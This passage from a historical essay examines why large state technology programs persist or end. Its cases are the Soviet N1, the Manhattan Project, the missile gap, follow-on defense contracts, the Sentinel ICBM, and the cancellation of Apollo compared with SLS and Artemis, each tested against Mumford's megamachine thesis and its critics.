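Sergei Korolev, the former prisoner, wanted to build a giant rocket called the N1. He asked Valentin Glushko, the country's leading engine designer, for its engines, but they disagreed about fuel. Glushko wanted chemicals that ignite on contact with each other and can stay in the tanks for long periods. Korolev thought them too poisonous and wanted kerosene and liquid oxygen. Khrushchev later recalled inviting both men to his country house, where he tried and failed to reconcile them. Korolev turned to Nikolai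 Kuznetsov, who had mostly built aircraft engines. Kuznetsov's engines were efficient but small, so the N1's first stage needed 30 of them, compared with five on the Saturn V's first stage.

Another designer, Vladimir Chelomei, had hired Khrushchev's son and was doing well. In August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech, the Soviet government approved a Moon landing. It assigned the landing to Korolev and a separate flight around the Moon to Chelomei, using different rockets and spacecraft. After Khrushchev fell from power that October, Chelomei lost much of his influence, and officials moved Korolev's spacecraft onto Chelomei's rocket. Korolev died in January 1966.

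The N1 flew four times, without a crew, and failed each time:

- In February 1969, a fire broke out and the engines shut down after about a minute.
- That July, it fell back and destroyed its launch pad, less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed on the Moon.
- In June 1971, it rolled out of control.
- In November 1972, it broke up shortly before the first stage was due to separate.

The N1 program had no stand for firing the complete first stage, so the engines first ran together in flight. The Air Force had taken a similar risk with Thor, but Thor had one main engine and was cheap enough that the Air Force could afford to lose many of them. In 1974, Glushko took over Korolev's old organization and stopped work on the N1.

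The Soviet Union started late and had less money, and its generals cared more about missiles, but rivalry also contributed to the failure. The dispute over fuel directly affected the design, and the divided program spread scarce engineers across competing projects. The American services had quarreled just as bitterly over Thor and Jupiter, but by 1961 NASA had taken over von Braun's team, and the government could give the whole landing to one civilian agency.

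The Soviet case does not fully fit any of the three answers. Mumford expected command to be strongest under a dictatorship, and McDougall thought the Soviet Union was the original technocracy, yet its leaders took years to choose a goal and never settled on one organization to pursue it. The pluralists predict this rivalry between organizations well, but they usually attribute bargaining to how American politics disperses power. Soviet designers bargained because the leaders depended on a few experts and could not easily judge between them.

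### Objections to the megamachine, and the best reply

The Thor and Jupiter missiles illustrate the objection that any evidence can be made to fit Mumford's concept. If Eisenhower had chosen one missile, that could have been taken as evidence of central command. He approved both, which can be taken as evidence of a system growing without regard to need. A stricter test, requiring a command that somebody can name, would include Kennedy's goal for Apollo but exclude the contest between the two missiles.

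The historian Thomas Hughes based his objection on what he found inside such projects. His *Rescuing Prometheus* (1998) includes a history of Atlas in which officers, scientists and companies negotiate over authority and improvise solutions to unforeseen problems. Hughes admired these people and mostly chose projects that worked, so he may have made improvisation look more successful than it usually is. But his evidence is hard to reconcile with Mumford's claim that the bureaucracy "originates nothing".

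Others thought Mumford's ideas were too broad or that he blamed the wrong thing. Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) took the fear of uncontrolled technology seriously, but noted that the word "technology" had once meant the practical arts and now covered tools, organizations, methods and almost everything else. The meaning of "megamachine" expanded in a similar way, from a gang of laborers to a whole society. The New York Review of Books objected that Mumford blamed scientists' habits of thought for a political decision, like the one to support farm prices.

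The best defense of Mumford is that, although the bargaining was real, the Army and the Air Force were fighting over who would build a 1,500-mile missile, and neither suggested doing without one. Wilson had doubted that the missile was worth its price, and Eisenhower told his advisers that he did not want it in quantity, because the country could not "fight that kind of war". Two kinds still went into production. GAO's auditors criticized the Air Force for delay and waste but did not question the missiles' purpose. Such bargaining can make a program larger, since the easiest way to settle a dispute over shares is to give everyone a share.

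The same is partly true of Apollo. In May 1961, Gallup asked Americans whether they would spend $40 billion to send a man to the Moon, and 58 percent said no. Few of the people Johnson consulted would have said no. Wiesner questioned the route to the Moon and Webb questioned the priority of the landing, but the disputes inside the government were mostly about how to carry out the program.

This reply is persuasive, but it gives up much of Mumford's original claim. People who want the same thing for different reasons do not need a king, and they are not parts of a machine in the sense Mumford took from Reuleaux. They are closer to a coalition, which can drop a project when its members want something else more. In 1957 the Air Force canceled the Navaho, a long-range cruise missile, after spending about $700 million on it, because ballistic missiles now looked better. This shows that an expensive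 program could be stopped, although the money and the engineers went on to other missiles.

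## How weapons programs outlast their purposes

The Air Force could cancel the Navaho missile in 1957 because another kind of missile did its job better. A program is harder to stop when its job has disappeared but its staff, factories and budget remain. A program is self-perpetuating if those who run, supply or depend on it keep it going after its stated purpose has been met or has lapsed. Mumford thought megamachines generally behaved this way. A program's survival doesn't prove that it is self-perpetuating, though, because someone may have found a good new use for it.

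### The bomb after the German threat had gone

Fear of a German bomb started the Manhattan Project. In November 1944, an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were nowhere near building one. British atomic scientists had known this since the summer of 1943, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but they seem to have made little effort to tell the Americans, who did not accept what they were told.

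The news made almost no difference to the work. About a quarter of the project's spending through August 1945 came after its original reason had lapsed. Its leaders could still point to the war with Japan, whose fleet the Military Policy Committee had discussed as a target as early as May 1943. Probably nobody would have started so expensive a project in 1942 just to defeat Japan, but by December 1944 the government had already paid for most of it, and finishing must have looked like a bargain.

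Few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to go on, which CERN Courier calls remarkable because it was common knowledge there that Japan could not make its own bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team who had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb, did question it and left before Christmas 1944. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. He wrote that the most common reason others gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work.

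Security officers had a thick file on Rotblat, including an accusation that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb (Pugwash History, 2009). They let him go but did not allow him to tell his colleagues why, so his example could not influence anyone. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, thinks the usual story of a purely moral departure is too simple, and notes that the story apparently did not become public until Rotblat's 1985 article. The account of Groves's remark therefore depends on a memory some forty years old, though Rotblat specified that he was giving its meaning and not the exact words.

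Peace slowed the program much more than the news about Germany had. Many scientists went back to their universities, and the United States had only nine atomic weapons in mid-1946 and thirteen a year later. The stockpile grew rapidly after the Soviet test of 1949 and the outbreak of the Korean War, from about 300 weapons in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960, when the Soviet Union had roughly 1,600. Competition with a real rival explains why the Americans resumed building but does not easily explain a lead of more than ten to one.

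### Eisenhower's two warnings

Eisenhower gave his farewell address on January 17, 1961, three days before leaving office. The National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)* notes that he had slowed the growth of military spending despite pressure to build more. He said in the address that the country had once relied on makers of plowshares to make swords when it needed them, but now had a permanent arms industry. Three and a half million people worked directly in defense, and annual military spending exceeded the net income of all American corporations.

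Eisenhower thought the country needed this industry, but he worried about the "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought" that the military-industrial complex might acquire. "Unsought" includes influence that distorts policy without anyone planning it. A general who wants the best missile, a company that wants to keep its engineers and a senator who wants jobs at home may all be sincere.

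His second warning gets less attention. He said research had become so expensive that a government contract was turning into "virtually a substitute for intellectual curiosity", and that federal money might come to dominate the nation's scholars. He also saw the opposite danger, that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". Mumford's priesthood resembles this elite, but the government was clearly the stronger party when it revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954.

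Eisenhower saw an "alert and knowledgeable citizenry" as the remedy. But it was hard for citizens to be knowledgeable about subjects their government kept secret, as the recent argument over Soviet missiles had shown.

### The missile gap

After Sputnik, Democrats and supporters of the Air Force claimed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. Eisenhower doubted that it existed, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, but he would not publish the evidence. The official American estimates changed as follows:

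| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs | For when |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 10 prototypes | between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | 100 | 1960 |
| August 1958 | perhaps 500 | 1961, or 1962 at the latest |
| Early 1960 | 35 | mid-1960 |
| Early 1960 | 140 to 200 | mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers | the time of the estimate |

The last row comes from the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, an intelligence estimate that made a "sharp downward revision" based on new information. Even the revised figure was probably too high. A later estimate, which the Office of the Historian also reproduces, found that the Soviets had stopped deploying their first ICBM after four launchers at a single complex.

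The 1958 estimate was of what Soviet industry could build, not what Soviet leaders had decided to build. Their first ICBM, a version of the rocket that had launched Sputnik, was huge and took hours to prepare, so they waited for a better one. Institutional interest probably also affected the numbers. Air Force intelligence tended to give the highest figures, and the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave the lowest. British analysts, who had much the same raw information and no stake in that competition, came closer on ICBMs but did poorly on shorter-range missiles.

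A 1968 paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* argues that the estimates of Soviet missiles contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. The agency was defending its own work, but its argument has some merit because the official estimates were already falling when Kennedy campaigned on the gap.

Kennedy's government learned in 1961 that the estimate of Soviet missiles was wrong and that the United States was ahead, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. McNamara said in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans the country would not have needed so large an arsenal. But he had also turned down Air Force requests for many more missiles, and the Soviet threat did eventually appear. American intelligence put the number of Soviet launchers at 205 to 235 in mid-1964 and expected 250 to 350 a year later. The alarm was premature by several years, and in that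 time the United States committed itself to a much larger force.

### The follow-on imperative

The political scientist James Kurth (1984) tests strategic, bureaucratic, democratic and economic explanations against the main weapons decisions of the Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon years. He develops an economic explanation based on what he calls the follow-on imperative, in which the government gives a company a new contract, usually for a similar weapon, as its production line nears the end of the old one. Without new work, the company would lose its engineers, the armed service would lose a supplier, and a member of Congress would have to explain the layoffs. Kurth also describes a "bail-out" imperative, in which the government gives a contract to a company in financial trouble.

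Lockheed's submarine missiles fit the pattern. The company built Polaris, then its successors, Poseidon and Trident. But the Navy might have chosen Lockheed anyway because it had the most experience, so the sequence of contracts alone can't show whether Kurth's theory is right. The timing of the contracts is better evidence. If Kurth is right, a new contract should arrive when a production line is about to close, whether or not the threat has changed.

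The Navy designed the Seawolf submarine to hunt advanced Soviet submarines. In 1992, after the Soviet Union broke up, President George H. W. Bush tried to end the program at one boat, but Congress kept a second. The Clinton administration then asked for a third, openly arguing that the shipyard in Connecticut needed work until the next class of submarine was ready. It wanted the third boat largely to preserve the country's ability to build submarines, which was reasonable because a closed yard may take many years to replace.

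Land-based missiles show that the imperative to replace each weapon with a new one is only a tendency. The United States stopped producing ICBMs around the end of the Cold War and ordered no successor for three decades. When it finally did, the program ran into trouble, which the Pentagon attributed partly to an "atrophied" ICBM industry, Arms Control Today reports. Boeing, which had built the Minuteman, dropped out of the competition to replace it, and the contract went to Northrop Grumman.

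Many other production lines disappeared too. The number of major defense contractors fell from 51 in the 1990s to five, according to a Defense Department report discussed in Georgetown Law's *A Practical Policy Agenda for the U.S. Defense Industrial Base*. Georgetown Law adds that a buyer with few suppliers may have little power over them even if it is their only customer. The mergers eliminated many companies that might have demanded follow-on contracts, but made the remaining ones harder to refuse. The government's own arsenals, depots and laboratories shrank less than private industry. Jacques Gansler, a former Pentagon procurement chief cited by the Cato Institute, attributed this to support in Congress and the armed services.

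### Contracts in every district

A company can protect a weapons program by buying parts from suppliers in as many congressional districts as possible. *Politics and Defense Capabilities* (2014) argues that legislators often alter military programs to protect local jobs and justify the changes by appealing to national security, future markets or the need to preserve the defense industry. This motive is plausible, but it is harder to show that the contracts change votes.

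In a 1990 study of congressional votes on strategic weapons, the political scientist James Lindsay found that members' general views on defense mattered more than the money going to their districts. Kenneth Mayer, in *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting* (1991), found little sign that the Pentagon awarded major contracts to win votes. However, such studies have difficulty isolating the effect of local interests. If a company has suppliers almost everywhere, nearly every member has a local interest in the weapon, which leaves few others for comparison. A district with a missile factory may also elect someone who would have supported missiles anyway.

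The B-1 bomber and the F-22 fighter suggest that having suppliers in many states helps a weapons program but doesn't guarantee its survival. Rockwell's B-1 had suppliers in 48 states when President Jimmy Carter canceled it in 1977, and Congress let the cancellation stand. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned on a military buildup, revived the bomber four years later. In 2009, Secretary of Defense Robert Gates stopped the F-22 at 187 aircraft. Its builder, Lockheed Martin, had suppliers in more than 40 states, but the Senate voted 58 to 40 against buying more. The Heritage Foundation's *Pragmatism, Populism, and How Americans Think About Investing in Defense* criticizes Gates for cutting procurement so deeply. Lockheed Martin was also building the F-35, which Gates strongly supported, so the company lost one fighter contract while another was growing.

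*The Many Lines of Defense*, an article on how the United States buys weapons, rejects the idea of a unified military-industrial complex in favor of something close to pluralist bargaining, and these cases fit that conclusion. Eisenhower's phrase is still useful if it isn't taken to mean that companies, armed services and legislators always agree on what to buy.

### Technological momentum

Thomas Hughes, the historian who wrote about the building of Atlas, gave an explanation that depends less on lobbying. He thought people shape a technical system fairly easily while it is young. As it grows, it acquires machines, skilled staff, suppliers, regulations and debts, all suited to what it already does. Changing course then becomes expensive, and the next similar project looks cheap. Hughes called this "technological momentum".

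Thomas Hughes first worked out the idea of technological momentum in a 1969 article on the German chemical industry. BASF had learned to make ammonia by combining nitrogen with hydrogen at very high pressure, and during the First World War its plants supplied the explosives industry. After the war, its engineers and equipment were suited mainly to high-pressure chemistry, so the company turned to making methanol and then gasoline from coal. Synthetic gasoline cost far more than ordinary gasoline, and in 1933 BASF's successor, IG Farben, agreed to expand production for the Nazi government in return for a guaranteed price. The engineers had not set out to help Hitler, but they needed a use for their technique and his government offered one.

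The Manhattan Project had acquired momentum of this kind by late 1944, when its plants were running and its scientists badly wanted to see the result. Unlike Mumford's megamachine, momentum can be stopped by outsiders, though not easily. In 1964, President Johnson began closing reactors at Hanford, saying that the government should not run nuclear plants just to provide jobs once it had met its needs. Eight of the nine had shut by 1971. The government ordered the last one closed that year too, but let it restart after local protests. Its defenders could also cite a second purpose, supplying steam for electricity, and it ran until 1987.

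### Whether the growth had a limit

Mumford wrote that the atomic energy program had cost $35 billion in twenty years, "more than the total amount of American military expenditures on the Second World War". The war cost about $300 billion:

$35 billion ÷ $300 billion = 0.12

The program therefore cost about an eighth as much as the war. Adjusting for inflation would make that fraction even smaller, because a dollar bought more in 1944 than in 1960. Mumford's other figure, more than $50 billion a year for the Cold War as a whole, is about right for the 1960s. At that rate, again without adjusting for inflation, every six years the country spent as much as it had on the Second World War, so he could have made his point with correct numbers.

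Later figures cast more doubt on his claim that the megamachine had no built-in way to control its growth. *The US Defense Economy* (Amara and Franck, 2021) describes the military's share of national output as significant but decreasing. The share fell from about 9 percent in 1961 to about 3 percent in the early 2020s, and corporate profits now far exceed military spending, the reverse of what Eisenhower reported. Both changes happened partly because the economy grew so much. After inflation, the United States spends considerably more on its military than it did in 1961, so the falling share shows that the military did not take over the economy, but it does not show that anyone cut the military back.

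The nuclear stockpile did shrink after peaking at 31,255 weapons in 1967, three years before Mumford's book came out, though the government kept the figures secret for decades. There were 22,217 weapons in 1989, about half as many five years later, and 3,748 in 2023, 88 percent below the peak. The steepest cuts came as the Soviet Union collapsed, when a program driven by its own growth should have been hardest to cut.

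The United States has kept all the main parts of its nuclear weapons system: land-based missiles, submarine-based missiles, bombers, and the laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore. Presidents seem to have found it much easier to reduce the number of weapons than to give up a whole category of them.

### Sentinel

The Sentinel ICBM is the current test of this. The Air Force wants it to replace the Minuteman III, which entered service in 1970. In 2020, the Air Force expected Sentinel to cost about $77.7 billion. *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (Losey, 2026) reports that by January 2024 the program was heading for about $160 billion. The Pentagon then proposed a modified version costing $140.9 billion, still 81 percent over the original estimate. That figure excludes a new warhead, which will cost another $15.9 billion, according to Arms Control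 Today's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review*.

Congress had passed a law for such cases, the Nunn-McCurdy Act. If a weapon's unit cost rises 25 percent or more above its baseline, the Defense Department must end the program unless a senior official certifies that it meets five conditions. DoD News' *Department of Defense announces results of Sentinel Nunn-McCurdy Review* lists them:

- The weapon is essential to national security.
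- No cheaper alternative would meet the military's requirements.
- The new cost estimate is reasonable.
- The weapon matters more than the programs that will lose money to pay for it.
- Its managers can control further costs.

The certification requirement is nominally the built-in control that Mumford said the megamachine lacked, but the official who certifies a weapon works for the department that wants it. In July 2024, William LaPlante, the under secretary in charge of buying weapons, certified Sentinel, but he also withdrew its approval for full development and told the Air Force to restructure it.

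Most of the extra cost comes from the silos and launch centers, which the Air Force had hoped to reuse. It found that many were too old, and in 2025 it decided to dig 450 new silos. Up to 120 of the new silos could be on land the Air Force does not yet own (Hadley, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*, 2026). The project also needs more than 5,000 miles of fiber-optic cable across five states (Defense One, *Cost estimate for new Sentinel ICBM plan won’t arrive until year’s end*, 2026). The total cost was still unknown in February, when General Dale White, who oversees the program, told reporters that he did not "foresee any funding challenges".

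The Air Force finished stacking an inert Sentinel missile in September 2026 (Stassis, 2026, *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*). The new cost figures were still not ready that month, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*. Officials aimed to restart full development in December and field the first missiles in the early 2030s.

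In its 2026 review of weapons programs, the GAO found that about 18 percent of the software coding was complete and that the amount of code was largely unchanged since late 2024. The first flight has moved from March 2028 to 2027, but only because the Air Force will now launch the first five missiles from a pad above ground. The first launch from a silo, which is how the missile would be used, has slipped to spring 2030.

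Sentinel's purpose has not clearly lapsed. Russia still has a large nuclear force, China has built hundreds of new silos, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Admiral Rich Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, calls Sentinel "essential". However, the GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026) says that the Air Force may have to keep the Minuteman III until 2050 because of delays, 14 years longer than planned. The GAO warns that parts and maintenance will be a problem. But if the old missile can last that long, replacing it was less urgent than the original schedule implied.

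Kurth's theory explains little here, since no ICBM production line was running when the program began. Local interests explain more, since senators from the states with missile bases have defended the land-based force for years, and Congress has repeatedly barred the Air Force from keeping fewer than 400 ICBMs. Momentum probably plays a part too, because the bases, crews and war plans already exist.

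The condition about alternatives is also narrow, because LaPlante had to certify that nothing cheaper would meet the military's requirements, and those requirements already assumed a land-based missile. The review could reject a particular missile, but it was not designed to determine whether the country needed land-based missiles at all. France considered that question in 1996, decided that submarines and aircraft were enough, and dismantled its land-based missiles.

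## Why Apollo was cancelled

While astronauts were still flying to the Moon, American leaders asked whether the country needed to keep sending them, as France later asked whether it needed its land-based missiles. At their peak, NASA and its contractors employed more than three times as many people as the Manhattan Project. Apollo took up to 60 percent of NASA's effort, and in 1973 the agency told Congress that the program had cost $25.4 billion. Its cancellation makes Apollo the hardest case for the view that programs of this size generally keep themselves going and nobody can stop them.

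### Cuts before the first landing

NASA's budget peaked several years before anyone walked on the Moon:

| Fiscal year | Budget (billions of 2025 dollars) | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 14.9 | 0.76% |
| 1962 | 27.1 | 1.18% |
| 1963 | 52.8 | 2.29% |
| 1964 | 70.1 | 3.52% |
| 1965 | 69.8 | 4.31% |
| 1966 | 64.9 | 4.41% |
| 1967 | 59.4 | 3.45% |
| 1968 | 52.0 | 2.65% |
| 1969 | 42.9 | 2.31% |
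| 1970 | 37.6 | 1.92% |
| 1971 | 31.3 | 1.61% |
| 1972 | 29.6 | 1.48% |
| 1973 | 28.8 | 1.35% |
| 1974 | 24.0 | 1.21% |
| 1975 | 23.0 | 0.98% |

Adjusted for inflation, the budget fell 39 percent between 1964 and 1969, the year of the first landing. Its share of federal spending rose until 1966 and then nearly halved in three years, partly because the Vietnam War was raising total spending.

The workforce followed a similar path. According to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, the number of contractor employees grew from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* gives a peak of 390,000 people in industry, 33,000 in NASA's centers and 10,000 in universities, and a reduction of 190,000 by 1969:

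390,000 + 33,000 + 10,000 = 433,000 at the peak

433,000 − 190,000 = 243,000 in 1969

So 44 percent of the jobs had gone by the year of the first landing. By 1974 only 126,000 were left.

In his foreword to the *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976), NASA's deputy administrator George Low attributed the lower costs of 1967 and 1968 to Apollo's move from development and procurement to flying. This must account for much of the fall, since a rocket needs fewer engineers once it is finished. But it doesn't explain why the engineers had no new rocket to work on.

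### Why nothing was ready to follow

NASA wanted to use Apollo's rockets and spacecraft for longer scientific missions. It estimated early on that these would cost $450 million in 1967, but it received $80 million. Logsdon (2014) writes in *Lessons from the Past* that between 1966 and 1968 President Johnson approved none of NASA's proposals for the period after Apollo, and left the question to his successor. NASA's share of the non-defense money that Congress votes each year fell from 19 percent in 1966 to just over 8 percent when Richard Nixon took office. Johnson made the largest cut of any president, though he never decided that the country should do less in space.

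NASA's leaders had also been reluctant to ask for much. James Webb, who ran the agency until 1968, explained why in his foreword to Levine's *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era* (1982). NASA's strongest allies in Congress and the press kept warning him that any sign of a large, expensive program beyond Apollo would lose him the support he needed to finish Apollo. He recalled several attempts, some of which nearly worked, to cut Apollo so far that NASA could not have been sure of success. Levine thought NASA's long-range planning inadequate, and Webb did not really deny it. Webb had an obvious interest in defending his record, but his account fits the budget figures. It also helps explain why Kurth's follow-on imperative failed here, since NASA was afraid to request the new contract that should have arrived as the old production line closed.

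NASA ended production of the Saturn V on August 1, 1968, almost a year before the first landing, according to *On this day in space! Aug. 1, 1968*. It had ordered 15 and eventually flew 13. Logsdon attributes the suspension of production to Nixon, who was not yet president in August 1968. The two accounts are compatible if a new president could still have reversed the 1968 decision and Nixon's budgets made it final.

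These cuts hurt places that depended on NASA. In the late 1960s the agency accounted for 57 percent of the jobs in Hancock County, Mississippi, 22 percent in Brevard County, Florida, and 17 percent in Huntsville, Alabama, according to Pew Charitable Trusts (2013). Members of Congress from such places had good reason to fight for new work, but they could not get enough to replace Apollo.

### Nixon and the plan for Mars

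Soon after taking office in January 1969, Nixon set up a Space Task Group under Vice President Spiro Agnew to recommend what should come next. On August 4, two weeks after the first landing, NASA presented the group with a plan for a mission to Mars. The crew would leave Earth on November 12, 1981, and arrive on August 9, 1982. Before that, NASA hoped to build a space station, a reusable shuttle to supply it, a nuclear-powered ship for longer journeys, and bases on the Moon. The group recommended preparing to send people to Mars in the 1980s.

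Nixon turned this down within six months. In January 1970 he told NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, that polls and his own conversations showed support for cuts to the space program. In a statement that March, he said space spending would have to compete within "a rigorous system of national priorities". This was a demotion, since Apollo had held the highest priority by presidential order, and Logsdon thinks most later presidents have accepted it.

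Nixon admired astronauts as heroes, but his interest in the space program faded. *The Space Shuttle Decision* quotes his aide John Ehrlichman, who remembered him coming off a telephone call to astronauts on the Moon "as high as a kite". In November 1969 he sat through a rainstorm to watch Apollo 12 take off. A month later, as Logsdon recounts in *When Nixon Stopped Human Exploration* (2014), he told his staff that he saw no need to go to the Moon six more times, and in July 1971 he slept through a launch. He told an adviser that year that he was "not one of those space cadets", according to The Space Review.

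NASA dropped three planned landings in 1970. It gave up the first in January to free a Saturn V for Skylab, a small space station, and the other two later in the year to save money for future projects. After the explosion aboard Apollo 13 that April, Nixon also feared that astronauts would die during his presidency. He tried hard in 1971 to cancel Apollo 16 and 17, but his advisers talked him out of it. The last crew left the Moon on December 14, 1972.

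On January 5, 1972, Nixon announced that NASA would build the shuttle, the only large part of the Mars plan to survive. The space station it was meant to supply had not been approved, nor had anything beyond it. George Low had argued in October 1970 that the shuttle would keep astronauts flying "without a commitment to a major new manned mission goal". This appealed to Nixon because it avoided both the expense of such a goal and the embarrassment of ending human spaceflight. Jobs probably mattered too, because the aerospace industry was laying people off in California and he faced an election in November 1972.

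In October 1971, most members of a panel of the President's science advisers doubted that the shuttle could succeed without the kind of long-term national commitment that had sustained Apollo, and they saw no sign of one. McDougall later observed that Apollo's builders had developed the technology to reach a chosen destination, whereas the shuttle's builders chose the technology first and went wherever it could take them. The shuttle could reach only low Earth orbit, a few hundred miles up.

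### What made Apollo stoppable

Nixon blamed public opinion, and polls supported his claim. Gallup found in 1969 that 53 percent of Americans opposed trying to land on Mars and 39 percent favored it. In a 1970 Harris poll, only 39 percent thought the Moon landings had been worth their cost, according to Edwards-Levy's *What nearly 80 years of polls say about US attitudes on space*.

But Apollo had never been popular in this sense. Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, collected surveys from the 1960s and found that a majority thought Apollo was worth the cost only once, in July 1969 (53 percent). Throughout the decade, between 45 and 60 percent said the government was spending too much on space. Launius warns that answers about funding depend heavily on the wording of the question, and in October 1965 a majority did favor paying for trips to the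 Moon. Still, the public was about as doubtful when Kennedy started Apollo in 1961 as when Nixon wound it down, so public opinion can't explain why Nixon followed it when Kennedy had not.

Competition with the Soviet Union is a better explanation. Kennedy wanted to beat the Soviets to the Moon, and by 1969 the United States had done so. Logsdon argues that once the race was over, Nixon saw little to gain abroad or at home from further landings. Clay Thomas Whitehead, a White House aide who worked on space policy, said that nobody at NASA or elsewhere ever gave the White House a "compelling reason to push space".

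Apollo's visible success also contributed to its cancellation. Kennedy had set NASA a task and a deadline, and hundreds of millions of people watched on television as Neil Armstrong completed the task, so NASA could not claim that it was unfinished. Nuclear deterrence has no comparable end point. An Air Force general can always say that the missiles must stay ready for another year, and it is hard to prove him wrong.

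NASA's money, unlike the Manhattan Project's, came from a public budget that Congress voted on every year, so a president who wanted a smaller program only had to ask for less. However, Congress had used the same process to raise NASA's budget nearly fivefold between 1961 and 1964, so the process explains how politicians could stop Apollo but not why they wanted to.

The war in Vietnam and the condition of American cities were one reason for cancelling Apollo. *Newsweek*, quoted by Launius, wrote that they made space flight look like "an embarrassing national self-indulgence". In 1970, Nixon worried that people would compare any praise of the space program with his attitude to poverty. Yet the Minuteman missiles also had to compete for money in those years, and the government kept all 1,000 of them while the Soviet Union was building more of its own. Tight budgets seem to have been much more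 dangerous to Apollo because it no longer had a Soviet rival.

Apollo is weaker evidence that anyone can stop a program before it reaches its goal. The attempts to stop it that Webb remembered all failed, and even the 1967 fire that killed three astronauts only delayed the landing. Johnson and Nixon stopped what was meant to follow Apollo, along with three of the ten landings NASA had planned. That is still enough to contradict Mumford's claim that a megamachine cannot control its growth, because the program shrank as it approached its goal and closed soon after reaching it.

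### What survived

The cuts did not fall evenly. Between mid-1965 and mid-1968, NASA's budget dropped by a quarter after inflation, but the number of people on its own payroll hardly changed. The tables compiled by Van Nimmen and colleagues show who those people were:

| NASA's own employees | June 1965 | June 1968 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists and engineers | 13,265 | 14,221 | +7% |
| Professional administrators | 3,762 | 4,477 | +19% |
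| Trades and labor | 6,906 | 5,334 | −23% |
| All employees | 34,049 | 34,641 | +2% |

Nearly all of the reduction was among contractors' employees. NASA had spent about 90 percent of its money outside the agency since 1962, so it could shrink substantially by letting contracts run out, without dismissing many of its own staff.

Kurt Debus, director of the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, expected to manage a 20 percent cut mainly by not replacing people who left, since between 14 and 25 percent of the contractors' staff quit in a typical year. At Hanford, construction workers had left at about that rate every month. *Moonport*, a history of the launch site, reports that the cuts went deeper than Debus had predicted. By mid-1970, the Apollo launch workforce had fallen by half from its 1968 peak of 17,000. The number of civil servants at the center fell from 2,920 to 2,880 in the year to June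 1970.

NASA closed one center, a new electronics laboratory in Massachusetts, in 1970. The big Apollo centers in Alabama, Florida and Texas stayed open and worked on the shuttle. Some of Apollo's main contractors also worked on the shuttle, including the company that had built the Apollo command module.

NASA's budget then stopped falling. Since 1975 it has stayed between about $22 billion and $36 billion a year in 2025 dollars, and in 2026 it was $24.4 billion, roughly a third of the 1964 peak. Logsdon correctly stresses that NASA's share of federal spending kept declining, and that the agency has tried to do too much with too little ever since. But the amount changed little over fifty years in which NASA finished developing the shuttle, lost two shuttles and their crews, built a space station and retired the remaining shuttles. If the budget had depended on the mission, it should have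 changed much more.

### The Space Launch System and Artemis

In 2010, with the shuttle close to retirement, President Barack Obama proposed canceling Constellation, a program to return astronauts to the Moon. He wanted NASA to finish designing a new heavy rocket by 2015 and then start building it. Congress was unwilling to wait, and that September it passed a law ordering NASA to begin work on the Space Launch System (SLS), a rocket that critics called the Senate Launch System. The law required NASA to use existing contracts, workers and shuttle parts wherever practicable.

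Kurth's theory fits this decision well, since the new work arrived just as the old line was closing. The law specified the rocket's parts in more detail than its purpose. For the next few years, NASA planned to use it to visit an asteroid and eventually to travel to Mars. Under President Donald Trump, the destination became the Moon again and the program took the name Artemis. The rocket stayed much the same. Workers assemble its core at Michoud in New Orleans, where an earlier generation assembled stages of the Saturn V, and its main engines come from the shuttle.

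Congress wanted the SLS ready by the end of 2016, but it first flew in November 2022. Earlier that year, NASA's inspector general estimated that each of the first four launches would cost $4.1 billion, including the crew capsule and ground equipment. That is about a sixth of NASA's entire budget for 2026:

$4.1 billion ÷ $24.4 billion = 0.17

In 2025, the White House proposed retiring the Space Launch System, the rocket used for Artemis, after its third flight and cutting NASA's budget by 24 percent. Congress paid for two more flights that July, and in January 2026 it rejected nearly all of the other cuts. In April the White House proposed a 23 percent cut, but this time it asked for almost 10 percent more for the part of the budget that includes Artemis and 47 percent less for science. By then the President and Congress both wanted to keep sending people into space, though they disagreed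 about almost everything else in NASA's budget.

A crew flew around the Moon on Artemis II in 2026, and in an Ipsos poll just after the launch, 62 percent of Americans said that sending people into space was worth the cost. Apollo, with three times the money, never did as well in such polls. The next flight, Artemis III, was supposed to land on the Moon, but in February 2026 NASA changed it to a test of docking with commercial landers. Officials said in October that the test was on track for mid-2027, according to Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026). Its four astronauts will go no farther than low Earth orbit, NASA (2026) says, and Wall (2026) notes in *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight* that the agency has not set a firm date.

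NASA now hopes to land on the moon in 2028. It has not chosen between landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin, and CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reports that the agency will wait until tests show an obvious choice. Even if NASA keeps to this schedule, the landing will come about 18 years after Congress ordered the rocket, compared with eight years from Kennedy's speech to the Apollo landing.

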